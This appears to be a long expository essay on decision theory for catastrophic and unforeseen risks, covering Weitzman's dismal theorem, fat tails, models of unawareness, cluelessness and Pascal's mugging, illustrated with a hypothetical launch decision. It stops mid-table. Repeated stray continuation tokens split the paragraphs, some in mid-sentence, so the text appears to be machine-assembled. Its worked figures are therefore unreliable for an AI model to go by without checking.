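The newer evidence is less useful for judging whether the tail is fat. Studies usually report an upper 5% limit, and a high limit can come from a fat tail or from a thin one with a large spread. When Conte and Kelly wrote their survey, they knew of no study that had tested how fast the tail shrinks. Most temperature records also cover less than a century, while some feedbacks take several centuries to develop.

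The theorem is about consumption, which depends on how much damage warming does as well as how much warming there is. Weitzman points out that a standard formula, extended to 10°C of warming, puts the damage at only 19% of output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 200 years, that damage would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Growth of 1.9% a year without the damage would have the same effect. Nobody has observed an economy under such warming, so even a precise estimate of climate sensitivity would leave the size of the loss uncertain.

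*On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) makes a similar point about time. The higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach its final temperature, so warming by any given date may have a limit even if sensitivity does not. Some critics thought this limit refuted the theorem. Millner replies that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the loss of consumption, because consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature. The usual damage formulas rule this out only by assuming that people would still consume something at temperatures high enough to boil blood.

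### How fat does the tail have to be?

Nordhaus argues that a fat tail alone is not enough to produce an infinite result. Weitzman uses a Student-t distribution for the logarithm of consumption. Under that distribution, each further halving of a very low consumption level reduces the chance of falling below it by a smaller proportion than the last. Nordhaus considers a fat tail in consumption itself, where the chance of falling below a very low level c is proportional to c^κ. If κ is 3, each halving of c cuts the chance to an eighth. With this tail, expected marginal utility is infinite only if η is at least as large as κ.

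To estimate κ, Nordhaus collected data on output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. The estimates of κ were 4.2 for all declines of at least 15% and 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. Using a round value of 3, Nordhaus concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which is higher than economists normally find.

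That threshold appears to be one too high. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the probability density, but the data give the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is larger by one. The threshold for η is therefore 3, or about 2.4 for the worst declines. Weitzman uses an η of 2, which is within one standard error of 2.4. The worst declines are also weak evidence about a global disaster, because the most extreme ones all come from Liberia, which could still trade with other countries and receive aid from them.

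Another objection is that Weitzman's prior leaves out most of what scientists know. Nordhaus notes that they estimate climate sensitivity from physics and expert judgement as well as from past data. He uses 400,000 years of ice-core records to derive an upper limit of about 12°C for climate sensitivity. A firm limit makes the result finite, although Millner's point about damage still applies.

The infinite result depends less on Weitzman's particular prior than Millner suggests. Maximum entropy, another standard method for representing ignorance, gives a prior that falls exponentially with s, and Millner says that this makes the tail of the predictive distribution thin. The tail is thinner than a power law, but not thin enough to make the result finite. When growth is normal for any given s, expected marginal utility rises as exp(η²s²/2), which outgrows an exponential decline in s. For the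 result to be finite, the prior would have to fall about as fast as a narrow normal distribution.

### What an infinite marginal value means for policy

The theorem concerns the value of the first small unit of consumption sent to the future. Several economists, including Larry Karp, have pointed out that this unit can have infinite value without making it sensible to give up everything. Suppose future consumption has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being zero and is otherwise the same as today, with η = 2 and no discounting. The expected marginal utility of future consumption is then infinite. But once people have put something aside, future consumption can no longer be zero, and each further unit is worth less. The best amount to put aside is only about 2.9% of today's consumption.

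This works because the savings are certain to survive the disaster. Millner doubts that climate policy can offer such a guarantee. Cutting emissions makes extreme warming less likely but doesn't deliver a fixed amount of consumption in the worst case. In Millner's model, the probability density of very high temperatures T falls as T^(−g), and consumption at those temperatures falls as T^(−γ). Expected utility is then finite only if

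g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

A simple model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2, and a climate-economy model by Nordhaus uses γ = 2. With these values, the expected loss is finite only if η is below 1.5. If γ is 6.7, as Weitzman later estimated, η has to be below 1.15. If a policy can raise g enough to make the expected loss finite, society should do at least that much. If no policy can, all of them have an expected utility of minus infinity, and expected utility theory can't rank them in the ordinary way.

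As with the dropped pencil, losses that every option shares cancel out. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroid impacts too large for any policy to stop.

### How bad is losing everything?

Nordhaus and Millner both question a utility function that falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. With η above 1, this function implies that we should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller. People do not behave like this, and few would think they should. Weitzman's floor D avoids the problem by making the loss finite.

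Millner proposes a smoother solution, in which marginal utility is proportional to (ν + c/η)^(−η). Any ν above zero keeps marginal utility finite when consumption c is zero. For one fat-tailed distribution with η = 4, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces expected marginal utility by a factor of about 100 million. Raising ν further makes little difference. Millner concludes that reasonable values of ν can remove the sensitivity that worries Weitzman.

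However, a ν of 1 makes ruin surprisingly mild. An extra unit of consumption would be worth only 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as it is to people today. Losing all consumption would be only about 1.6 times as bad as it would be if every unit were worth today's marginal utility. The value of a statistical life implies a ratio of 100 or more. We could add a separate penalty for death, but choosing its size would raise the same question as choosing λ. Evidence on ν doesn't settle the matter either, since Conte and Kelly cite some estimates far above 1 and others below zero.

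Millner also uses a result by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky showing that if utility has any limits, some probabilities are small enough to ignore when choosing between two policies. How small they must be depends on the limits, just as the threshold for launching depended on U.

Even if each person's utility has a lower limit, society's total utility may not. Millner constructs a population in which there is no upper limit on how risk-averse a person can be. The most risk-averse people are a tiny minority, but they suffer so much from low consumption that total utility is minus infinity. This makes it risky to infer how bad a catastrophe would be for society from what a small sample of people would pay to avoid it.

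Finally, Millner criticizes Weitzman's model for tracking the welfare of an average person and ignoring how many people are alive. Millner prefers a rule that subtracts a fixed level from average utility and multiplies the result by the population. Catastrophes count for less under this rule than in Weitzman's model because few people are left to experience them. But the expected loss is still infinite if the population shrinks too slowly as consumption falls.

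### What survives of the theorem

Weitzman answered his critics in 2011 by calling infinity "a side show". He argued that the real problem is the result's dependence on assumptions about extremes that nobody can check. He offered a rough calculation instead of a formal bound. If a 1-in-20 chance of extreme warming threatened humanity, and a life were worth 200 years of income, each person should be willing to pay ten years of income to avoid it. He admitted that the calculation had many flaws, and used it to show how hard it is to find a convincing upper limit.

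Later models support him on some assumptions. In one that Conte and Kelly describe, society should pay 10% of consumption every year to prevent all warming if consumption can't fall below 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it can't fall below one ten-millionth of today's level. In another, society should pay 3–5% whether warming is capped at 20°C or at 50°C, but that model assumes 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of output.

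The right decision can be clear even when the value of avoiding a disaster is uncertain. Conte and Kelly cite an estimate that an economy without carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. If avoiding the risk is worth more than that, the policy is the same whether the value is 10% of output or 99%.

Weitzman's further claim, that uncertainty about disaster can matter more than the discount rate, is weaker. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, reports a study by the economist Simon Dietz that included extreme outcomes but capped losses at 99% of consumption. With emissions stabilised, the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $378 under one set of assumptions about discounting and risk aversion, and $224 under another. Both are far above the $43 that a US government group got from the same model, although the group also used a higher discount rate.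 Extreme outcomes and discounting both affect these results.

Learning can also reduce the danger if people can still change their policy. Conte and Kelly describe a model in which a few decades of temperature data thin the tail considerably, and the best policy is then close to what it would be under certainty. Weitzman was less hopeful about climate change, because about 40% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a thousand years after emissions stopped.

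The infinite result depends on unlimited losses and a very fat tail, so it does not show that society should pay any amount to avoid a disaster. It does still provide a test for cost-benefit analysis. If reasonable changes to the tail or to the worst possible loss reverse a decision, the expected value from any one model isn't enough to justify that decision.

We can apply this test to the launch example by giving the hidden catastrophe a range of sizes. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disutility of at least 1,000, and the chance of at least x falls as (1,000/x)^a. A smaller a means a fatter tail. The worst possible catastrophe has a disutility of U, and the other payoffs stay the same, so Trial is still worth 1.99. Launch is worth:

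| Tail exponent a | U = 100,000 | U = 1 million | U = 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.90 | 6.89 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 0.98 | −3.40 |
| ½ | −10.1 | −53.4 | −556 |

If a is 2, Launch is the best choice and U hardly matters, even though the tail is fat. If a is 1, the choice depends on U. If a is ½, Launch is worse than Hold for every U in the table.

The organisation has never seen such a catastrophe, so it has no data to estimate a from. Weitzman suggests that a policymaker who is equally unsure of a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because its losses are so much larger. If the organisation thinks exponents of 2 and 1 are equally likely and U is 80 million, Launch is worth about 1.75, slightly less than Trial. Giving any weight to an exponent of ½ lowers the value of Launch further.

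## What value can be given to an outcome nobody has thought of?

The fat-tail calculations treated the hidden catastrophe as a listed outcome, with a smallest size, a largest size and a probability for every size in between. We have none of these for an outcome nobody has thought of. Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, describe the problem as a paradox, because once people take a possibility into account, it is no longer unconsidered.

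People can have reason to think their list of possible outcomes is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Before the discovery of HIV, nobody could have estimated the chance of an HIV epidemic, but anyone could have expected doctors to come across diseases they had never imagined. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, explain that such an expectation is reasonable because people who have discovered new possibilities know that their earlier lists were incomplete, which gives them grounds to think the present list is incomplete too. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks will be too favourable to poorly understood projects. But this reasoning doesn't supply a probability or a utility for the next surprise.

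### An outcome below the bottom of the list

Grant and Quiggin's formal model starts with the situations the decision-maker can describe, such as "the launch succeeds" and "the known failure happens". Each has one version in which the listed result follows and another, a surprise state, in which the decision-maker's understanding no longer holds and something else may follow. The decision-maker has probabilities for the ordinary situations but none for surprise, which could have any probability from 0 to 1.

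The listed outcomes run from a worst to a best. The model adds two outcomes that have no description, an unforeseen bad one that ranks below the worst listed outcome and an unforeseen good one that ranks above the best. Both can occur only in surprise states. Actions then fall into three groups:

- those that could lead to the unforeseen bad outcome, whatever else they could lead to
- those that could lead to the unforeseen good outcome but not the bad one
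- those that could lead only to listed outcomes.

Launch belongs to the first group. Trial belongs to the last, because even an unforeseen failure would be no worse than −5. Hold also belongs to the last group, and it is surprise-free, meaning its result is the same with or without a surprise.

Four axioms determine how to choose. The first covers actions that lead only to listed outcomes. For each ordinary situation, the decision-maker assigns a utility to the range between the result without a surprise and the result with one, then averages these utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the situations. For surprise-free actions, this is ordinary expected utility. Under the second axiom, every action that could lead to the unforeseen bad outcome is worse than getting the worst listed outcome for certain. Under the third, every action in the "good but not bad" group is better than getting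 the best listed outcome for certain. Under the fourth, the decision-maker compares actions within the same group by replacing the unforeseen bad outcome with the worst listed one and the unforeseen good outcome with the best listed one, then applying the first axiom.

Grant and Quiggin use the model to explain two versions of the precautionary principle, for choices in which a surprise never improves the result. Under the strong version, people should choose a surprise-free option if one is available. Under the weak version, they should choose an option that can lead only to listed outcomes, if one is available. In the launch example, the strong version requires Hold, while the weak version rules out Launch and allows either Hold or Trial.

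The axioms always support the weak form in such choices. They support the strong form only if every option is either surprise-free or open to the unforeseen bad outcome, and Trial is neither. To choose between Trial and Hold, the organisation has to value the range from −5 to 2. Grant and Quiggin don't specify how, but a simple approach is to give the bad end a fixed weight w and the good end 1 − w. Trial is then worth 2(1 − w) − 5w = 2 − 7w, which beats Hold if w is below 2/7. The weight expresses how cautious the organisation is about a surprise whose probability it doesn't know, and is not itself a probability.

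### Pilot projects

The strong form can rule out gathering information. In Grant and Quiggin's example, someone has to approve or reject a project that may carry a serious hazard they have never thought of. A study would reveal the hazard if it exists. To the person deciding, the study looks like a waste of money, because none of the outcomes they have thought of would change their decision. A fully informed adviser would recommend the study, but the strong form forbids it, because doing the study and then rejecting the project leaves the person worse off than rejecting it at once.

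Grant and Quiggin think this is too conservative and propose a modified form. It allows a plan that is open to bad surprises if a fallback limits the loss and the expected gain without a surprise is greater than that limit. When a bad surprise is less likely than not, such a plan is better on average than doing nothing, because the gain is larger and more probable than the loss.

The organisation could run Trial first and launch only if nothing goes wrong. In its model, launching is worth 8.9, and an unforeseen failure of Trial loses at most 5. The plan therefore qualifies as long as running Trial first reduces the value of the launch by less than 3.9. This assumes that Trial would reveal whatever could go wrong at full scale. A small trial might not, unlike the study in Grant and Quiggin's example, which always reveals the hazard.

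Doing nothing may also bring surprises. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon pricing and the precautionary principle*, estimates that cutting emissions by 90% over 40 years would cost about 3% of GDP, and argues that large surprises in this cost are unlikely. Continuing to emit could set off climate feedbacks that nobody has considered. Quiggin therefore considers stabilising the climate the cautious choice, even though it requires large changes to the economy.

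### Two problems with ranking the unforeseen last

The worst listed outcome in the launch example is the known failure, at −100. Under the second axiom, the organisation would have to prefer that failure for certain to a launch that might go wrong in an unforeseen way, even if this could happen only in a situation with a probability of one in a billion. If someone added an outcome of −1,000,000 to the list, the organisation would have to prefer even the certainty of that outcome to the launch. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which some people will gladly give up when the stakes are this high. But the axiom applies to every unforeseen bad outcome, including one only slightly worse than −100.

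The other problem appears if Hold is also open to the unforeseen bad outcome, for example because a competitor might launch something worse. All three options are then in the same group, and the fourth axiom replaces the unforeseen outcome with −100. If a surprise could happen in any situation, and the bad end of each range has weight w, the options are worth:

- Launch: 0.99 × (10 − 110w) − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 − 108.9w
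- Trial: 2 − 102w
- Hold: −100w.

Launch is now the best option for every w below 1. The same loss is possible under all three options, so it mostly cancels out and the ranking depends on the known payoffs. The slightest doubt about Hold has moved Launch from last place to first. Grant and Quiggin's model therefore works only when the organisation can identify at least one option with no unforeseen bad outcome. Ord and colleagues' comparison of how much more likely the catastrophe is under Launch than under Hold can be made without such an option, but it requires probabilities.

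### A utility for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add one outcome, x, to the known ones and define it as "none of the above". It may stand for one unknown outcome, several or none. Its utility can fall anywhere on the scale, depending on whether the decision-maker fears the unknown, is excited by it or is indifferent to it.

Their example is a choice between two medicines, each of which can succeed, fail or do something unforeseen. The two medicines together have nine possible combinations of results, four of which contain only known outcomes. Suppose the old medicine works 80% of the time and has no unknown effects, while the new one works 90% of the time, fails 9% of the time and has an unforeseen side effect 1% of the time. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen side effect u(x), the old medicine is worth 0.8 and the new one 0.9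 + 0.01u(x). A patient who values the side effect at less than −10 should therefore take the old medicine.

Such a patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed and still refuse to take it. Karni and Vierø point out that these two choices together are evidence of awareness of unawareness. Someone who considered only success and failure would take whichever medicine they thought more likely to succeed.

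The theory derives both the probability of x and its utility from choices. To find the probability, we can offer the organisation a choice between a bet that pays a prize if Launch leads to something not on the list and a lottery that pays the same prize with a known chance. If the organisation is indifferent when the lottery's chance is 1 in 1,000, it assigns x a probability of 1 in 1,000.

The utility of x, the unknown outcome, is harder to find. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would compare lotteries with getting x for certain, but nobody can promise x for certain, because something new might not turn up. People can promise "whatever new thing happens, if one does", so Karni and Vierø use only choices that give x when something new turns up. They also need an axiom that a person's preference between x and known outcomes in those situations doesn't depend on what the person would receive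 in other situations.

For example, we could ask the organisation to suppose that something unforeseen has happened. The organisation can either have the utility of Hold or take a gamble that gives x with probability r and a successful launch otherwise. If it is indifferent between the two when r is 1 in 501, its utility for x is −5,000, because a 1 in 501 chance of losing 5,000 balances a 500 in 501 chance of gaining 10.

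Karni and Vierø also describe how beliefs change after a discovery. If Trial revealed a new kind of fault, the probabilities of success and the known failure would keep their ratio of 99 to 1, although both might fall. The probability of meeting something else unforeseen could rise or fall. Exploring each new region of the Earth left less to discover, for example, while discovering the structure of DNA opened up questions nobody had asked before. The theory allows for both reactions, so the organisation can't use it to decide whether to be more or less worried about Launch after a surprise in Trial.

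### Doubt that depends on the action

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives a more recent model, for people who may be wrong about what causes what. Its example is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect the money, some escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The governor's model did not include breeding, so he could not have foreseen this result, whatever probabilities he gave to the outcomes he had considered.

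Someone who suspects such a gap but can't say what it is has two further numbers to consider. One is ξ(a), the doubt about action a, meaning the probability that it will lead to something the person's models can't explain. The other is v*, the person's "best guess" at the value of such a discovery. The value of an action is then

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value according to the models).

The full version includes the value of later decisions and lets the doubt change with experience. Because v* can be positive, the model can also describe an explorer who hopes to find something new, especially when the known options are poor.

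In the launch example, if v* = −5,000 and doubt about Launch is 0.001, Launch is worth 0.001 × (−5,000) + 0.999 × 8.9 = 3.89, compared with 0 for Hold. With only one decision to make, this is the same calculation as before, with doubt in place of q and −v* in place of U, so the thresholds for launching over holding don't change. The model shows that doubt should differ between actions, which Karni and Vierø's model also allows, but the decision is still just as sensitive to the value of the unknown.

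### Are all unknowns the same?

In both models every unforeseen outcome has the same utility, whichever action leads to it. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, argues that this is unrealistic. People might expect pleasant surprises from using AI in radiology and unpleasant ones from using it in warfare.

The assumption matters for Trial, whose worst surprise is only −5. The table uses a doubt of 0.001 for both Launch and Trial:

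| Utility of the unknown | Launch | Trial, with the same utility for the unknown | Trial, with its own worst case of −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 7.89 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| −5,000 | 3.89 | −3.00 | 1.99 |
| −10,000 | −1.11 | −8.00 | 1.99 |

If Trial and Launch share the same doubt and the same utility for the unknown, Trial can never be the best choice, because it carries the same penalty as Launch and offers a smaller benefit. If that utility is −10,000, the organisation would choose Hold, although Trial is better once we count its surprises at their real size. Lowering the doubt about Trial to about 1 in 715,000 would also give the right value, but it would treat surprises in Trial as rarer than in Launch, when they are milder and may be just as common.

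Vierø solves this by letting the utility of the unknown vary with the action and the situation. This also explains some choices that look irrational. Suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, and someone prefers the first to no vaccine but prefers no vaccine to the second. They expect a good surprise from the first and a bad surprise from the second, but an observer who records both as "vaccine" will think they are contradicting themselves.

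To test for this, we can compare two actions that have the same known result in every situation but one, where both lead to something unknown. A person who prefers one of them must have more than one kind of unknown in mind. The disadvantage of the theory is that it fits a great many choices, because it allows a separate utility for each action and situation. We can use it to explain the vaccine decision afterwards, but the person couldn't have used it beforehand to work out which vaccine to fear.

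### Where the number comes from

The organisation cannot use any of these models to decide whether the unknown should be worth −1,000 or −10,000. Karni and Vierø show how to infer the number from choices, but an organisation that is still deciding has no settled choices to infer it from. Economists also infer the value of a statistical life from choices, but they can compare those choices with records of how many people die in each job. Nobody has such records for outcomes that have never occurred. Halpern and colleagues call v* a best guess and offer no method for making it.

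An organisation might be able to estimate its doubt from how often its earlier projects produced results that were not on the list. Past surprises are less useful for estimating v*, because the organisation's records contain only the ones it survived. Those records would look much the same whether the worst possible surprise was worth −1,000 or −1,000,000.

One way to avoid guessing is to assume the unforeseen outcome is as bad as the worst listed outcome of the same action. Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, attribute this rule to the economist Shiri Alon. With a doubt of 0.001, the rule makes Launch worth 0.999 × 8.9 − 0.001 × 100 = 8.79, easily the best option. But this assumes nothing worse than the known failure can happen, and the organisation is unsure of that. The rule also rewards careless analysis, because an analyst who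 left the known failure off the list would make the unforeseen outcome look better too.

### Aversion to ignorance

Some people avoid actions they don't understand, even when the expected payoff is the same as for actions they do understand. Walker and Dietz imagine an oil trader who can think of only two things that affect the price of oil: peace and war in the Middle East. The trader expects a price between $70 and $115 a barrel with peace and between $85 and $130 with war, but doesn't know what would determine the price within either range. The trader can also bet on a racehorse called Mighty Monty, who will win if he has recovered from an injury and lose if he hasn't.

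The trader chooses a bet that pays $100 if the horse wins rather than one that pays $100 if oil rises above $110. The trader also chooses $100 if the horse loses rather than $100 if oil stays at or below $110. Expected utility theory can't explain both choices, because if the horse is more likely to win than oil is to rise above $110, it must be less likely to lose than oil is to stay at or below $110. People make the same pattern of choices with Ellsberg's urn because they don't know the probabilities, whereas the trader does so because they don't know how the situations they can describe lead to payoffs.

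Walker and Dietz represent such preferences in two steps. Within each situation, the decision-maker has probabilities for an action's possible payoffs, converts the payoffs into scores with a function φ, and averages the scores. The decision-maker then converts each average into a utility with a second function, u, and averages the utilities over the situations. For risks they understand, the decision-maker's utility function is the usual one, which is φ followed by u. They are averse to ignorance if u is convex (curves upwards). A spread of payoffs is then worth less to them if they don't understand it than if it comes from an ordinary lottery.

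Their policy example compares building wind farms with adding iron to the oceans so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. If the two have the same expected benefit but the possible effects of the iron vary more widely, a policymaker with this aversion will prefer the wind farms.

We can apply the same method to Launch, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of −5,000. Suppose φ(x) = −e^(−x/5,000), and let u reverse φ, so that utilities for understood risks don't change. One more unit of loss at −5,000 then counts 2.7 times as much as at 0. The value of Launch falls from 3.89 to 0.29, while Trial stays at 1.99 because its losses are too small for the curvature to matter. A fairly mild aversion to ignorance is therefore enough to change the best option from Launch to Trial.

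This does not settle whether the organisation should have such an aversion. If −5,000 already includes its fear of the unknown, as a utility derived by Karni and Vierø's method would, adding an aversion to ignorance counts that fear twice. Walker and Dietz's theory covers someone who doesn't know how an action leads to its results, but it assumes that every payoff lies within a known range, so there must be a known limit on how bad those results can be.

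### A range instead of a number

Every method so far gives each action a single value or ranks the actions. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that when our descriptions of the consequences are too coarse, we have no good reason to pick one value. "Launch causes an unforeseen disaster" could describe anything from a bankruptcy to human extinction. Any precise utility for it depends on how we fill in the details, which the evidence doesn't determine. DiGiovanni would therefore calculate each action's expected value under every plausible way of filling them in, and call one action better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

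If the organisation thinks the unknown outcome could be worth anything from −1,000 to −10,000, and keeps its doubt at 0.001, Launch is worth between −1.1 and 7.9. Trial is worth 1.99 throughout, so it is better than Hold. Launch and Trial are incomparable, because each is better for part of the range. But if the range runs from −10,000 to −100,000, Trial is better than Launch at every point, so the organisation doesn't need a more precise figure.

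DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the distant future. They have to consider far more consequences than the launch organisation does, and they have repeatedly discovered new considerations that changed their view of which actions help and which do harm. DiGiovanni concludes that the aim of doing the most good gives them no reason to prefer any action to any other. The conclusion doesn't extend to everyday decisions, where people understand the consequences better and have a record of success. People can also still act for other reasons, such as honesty and compassion.

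One reply is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out, like the unforeseeable good and bad effects of dropping a pencil. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which is larger gives us no reason to think they are exactly equal. Each consideration we discover should also change our view of what else we might have missed, and we have no reason to expect those changes to balance.

Another objection is that someone who can't compare two options may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. A person who can't compare a holiday in Cardiff with one in Bangkok might swap Cardiff for Bangkok, then swap Bangkok for Cardiff with a worse hotel. This is a standard argument for completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. DiGiovanni replies that the argument relies on a principle about sequences of choices that is less plausible than the case for incomparability.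 People can also avoid the loss by remembering what they gave up and refusing the second trade.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill raise the more basic objection that unawareness is no different in principle from ordinary uncertainty, since in both cases we lack information about the consequences and can still weigh them up. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least say exactly which outcomes we are weighing. The launch example partly supports both sides. The organisation can't justify exactly −5,000, but it may have good reasons to think the unknown outcome is worse than −6,898. At a doubt of 0.001, that is enough to choose Trial over Launch.

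## Can an outcome be so bad that expected utility stops working?

Every threshold so far applies only if a small enough chance of the catastrophe is worth taking. Some people think human extinction is so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it. This view conflicts with continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so anyone who holds it has to give up standard expected utility theory.

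### The continuity axiom

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) states the axiom for any three options where X is better than Y and Y is better than Z. Some gamble that gives X with a probability below 1, and Z otherwise, must be better than Y, and some gamble that gives X with a probability above 0, and Z otherwise, must be worse than Y.

Let X be a successful launch, Y be Hold and Z be the catastrophe. Continuity then implies that some chance of catastrophe is small enough to accept for the sake of a successful launch. If U is 80 million, for example, any chance below about 1 in 8 million is acceptable. A larger U lowers this threshold, but no finite U lowers it to zero.

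People accept such gambles with their own lives whenever they drive across town to save a few dollars. But drivers mostly risk their own lives for their own benefit, and someone could accept that while refusing any gamble with everyone's life. Another argument for continuity, which Kosonen mentions, is that people who violate it can be led through a series of choices to a sure loss.

### Infinite disutility

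The simplest way to express the view that nothing justifies the risk is to make U infinite. Launch is then worth 0.999 × 8.9 − 0.001 × ∞, which is minus infinity. It would still be minus infinity if q were 10⁻³⁰ instead of 0.001, so any positive q rules out Launch. The value of Trial doesn't change, because Trial can't lead to the catastrophe.

Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad causes a problem when the other options also carry some risk of it. If Hold has a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe and Trial has a one-in-a-trillion chance, all three options are worth minus infinity and the organisation can't rank them. A safety measure that cut the chance from one half to one in a million would also be worth minus infinity, so the organisation would have no reason to adopt it. Such ties would be common, since nobody can completely rule out extinction under any option.

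The same problem can arise when every outcome is finite, as in the dismal theorem. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence may support a probability distribution for humanity's future with an undefined expected value. If so, people who judge options only by expected value can't call any real option better than another.

### Comparing the chance of catastrophe first

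Under a lexical ranking, the organisation would compare the options' chances of catastrophe first and use expected utility only to break ties, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters are the same. This restores the ranking, so that Hold, with a 0.0005 chance of catastrophe, is better than Launch, with a 0.001 chance, and the safety measure is better than doing nothing.

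However, exact ties are rare. If Hold's risk were 0.0005 and Trial's were 0.000500001, the organisation would have to hold, even if Trial would cure cancer. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) discuss the equivalent for good outcomes, which they call infinity obsession. They imagine that our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and can either build a utopia or research ways of achieving infinite value. Infinity-obsessed descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research, because they would never become certain enough of the impossibility to stop. A society with a lexical ranking of catastrophes could likewise spend nearly everything on reducing an already tiny extinction risk.

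The ranking also needs a sharp line between catastrophes and outcomes that are merely terrible. If the death of everyone is a catastrophe and the death of all but a thousand people is not, the ranking implies that the organisation should accept the second for certain to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of the first.

### Pascal's mugging

We could instead keep every disutility finite but set no limit on its size. Continuity then holds for any three outcomes, and the organisation can trade risks against benefits. The best-known objection is a thought experiment in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. That number is far larger than 3^^^3, which is already a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion layers. You almost certainly don't believe the stranger, but at any ordinary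 tiny probability, the expected loss from 3^^^^3 deaths is still far worse than losing five dollars.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead makes the philosopher Blaise Pascal an offer. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet as much as one happy day. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep a promise. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which are worth 100 happy days in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every number is finite, so Pascal can't reject the offer by objecting to infinities.

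The mugger gains nothing by promising more if the probability that he will deliver falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Pascal finds bigger promises less believable, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Yudkowsky designed his example to avoid this limit. Under a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer, and 3^^^^3 has a very short description. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such threats override everything else.

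Another reply, from readers in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as refusing. This resembles the dropped pencil, but the mugger has made a specific threat, and people carry out their threats somewhat more often than they do the opposite. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a minute difference between the two probabilities is enough to give paying the higher expected utility.

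The launch organisation could face the same problem. If someone describes a scenario in which launching leads to a disutility of 10³⁰, and the organisation gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the expected utility of launching falls to about minus 10 billion. A slightly more probable scenario in which holding leads to an equally bad outcome would reverse the decision.

### A series of small steps

Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to keep tiny probabilities from deciding a choice. In their example, you have a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth taking because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. But after 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living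 for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die that night.

The argument also works for losses. The launch organisation's known failure is a certain loss of 100. A 0.999 chance of losing 1,000 seems worse, and a 0.999² chance of losing 10,000 seems worse still. If every further step of this kind is also worse than the one before, the organisation should accept the certain loss of 100 to avoid a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of an unimaginably large loss.

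There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept the conclusion, and let tiny chances of large enough stakes outweigh anything certain. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, although for losses it means extreme caution.
- Reject one of the steps, and say that at some point a slightly lower probability makes up for any increase in the loss, however large. They call this timidity.
- Deny that "worse than" is transitive, so that each step can be worse than the one before without the last being worse than the first.

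Beckstead and Thomas find all three very unattractive. Few decision theorists choose the third, because it means giving up transitivity, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Most of the debate is therefore about the other two.

### The case for letting tiny chances decide

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for the first response. Suppose someone says that a one-in-a-billion chance of a loss, however large, is never worse than a certain loss of 100. If they think a one-in-a-billion chance of some huge loss is worse than a certain loss of 1, then multiplying both losses by 100 changes their ranking, even though the probabilities stay the same. If they think it isn't worse than any certain loss, however trivial, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where a loss at the lower one, however large,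 is no worse than even the most trivial loss at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to believe than the conclusion the person wanted to avoid.

A further argument, which Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, sets out for good outcomes, doesn't assume expected utility theory at all. Here is a version for losses. We must choose between one certain death and a 28% chance of four deaths. Meanwhile, an unknown number of people will die on a distant planet that we can't affect:

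| | Probability 28% | Probability 24% | Probability 24% | Probability 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths here, certain option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths here, risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths on the distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
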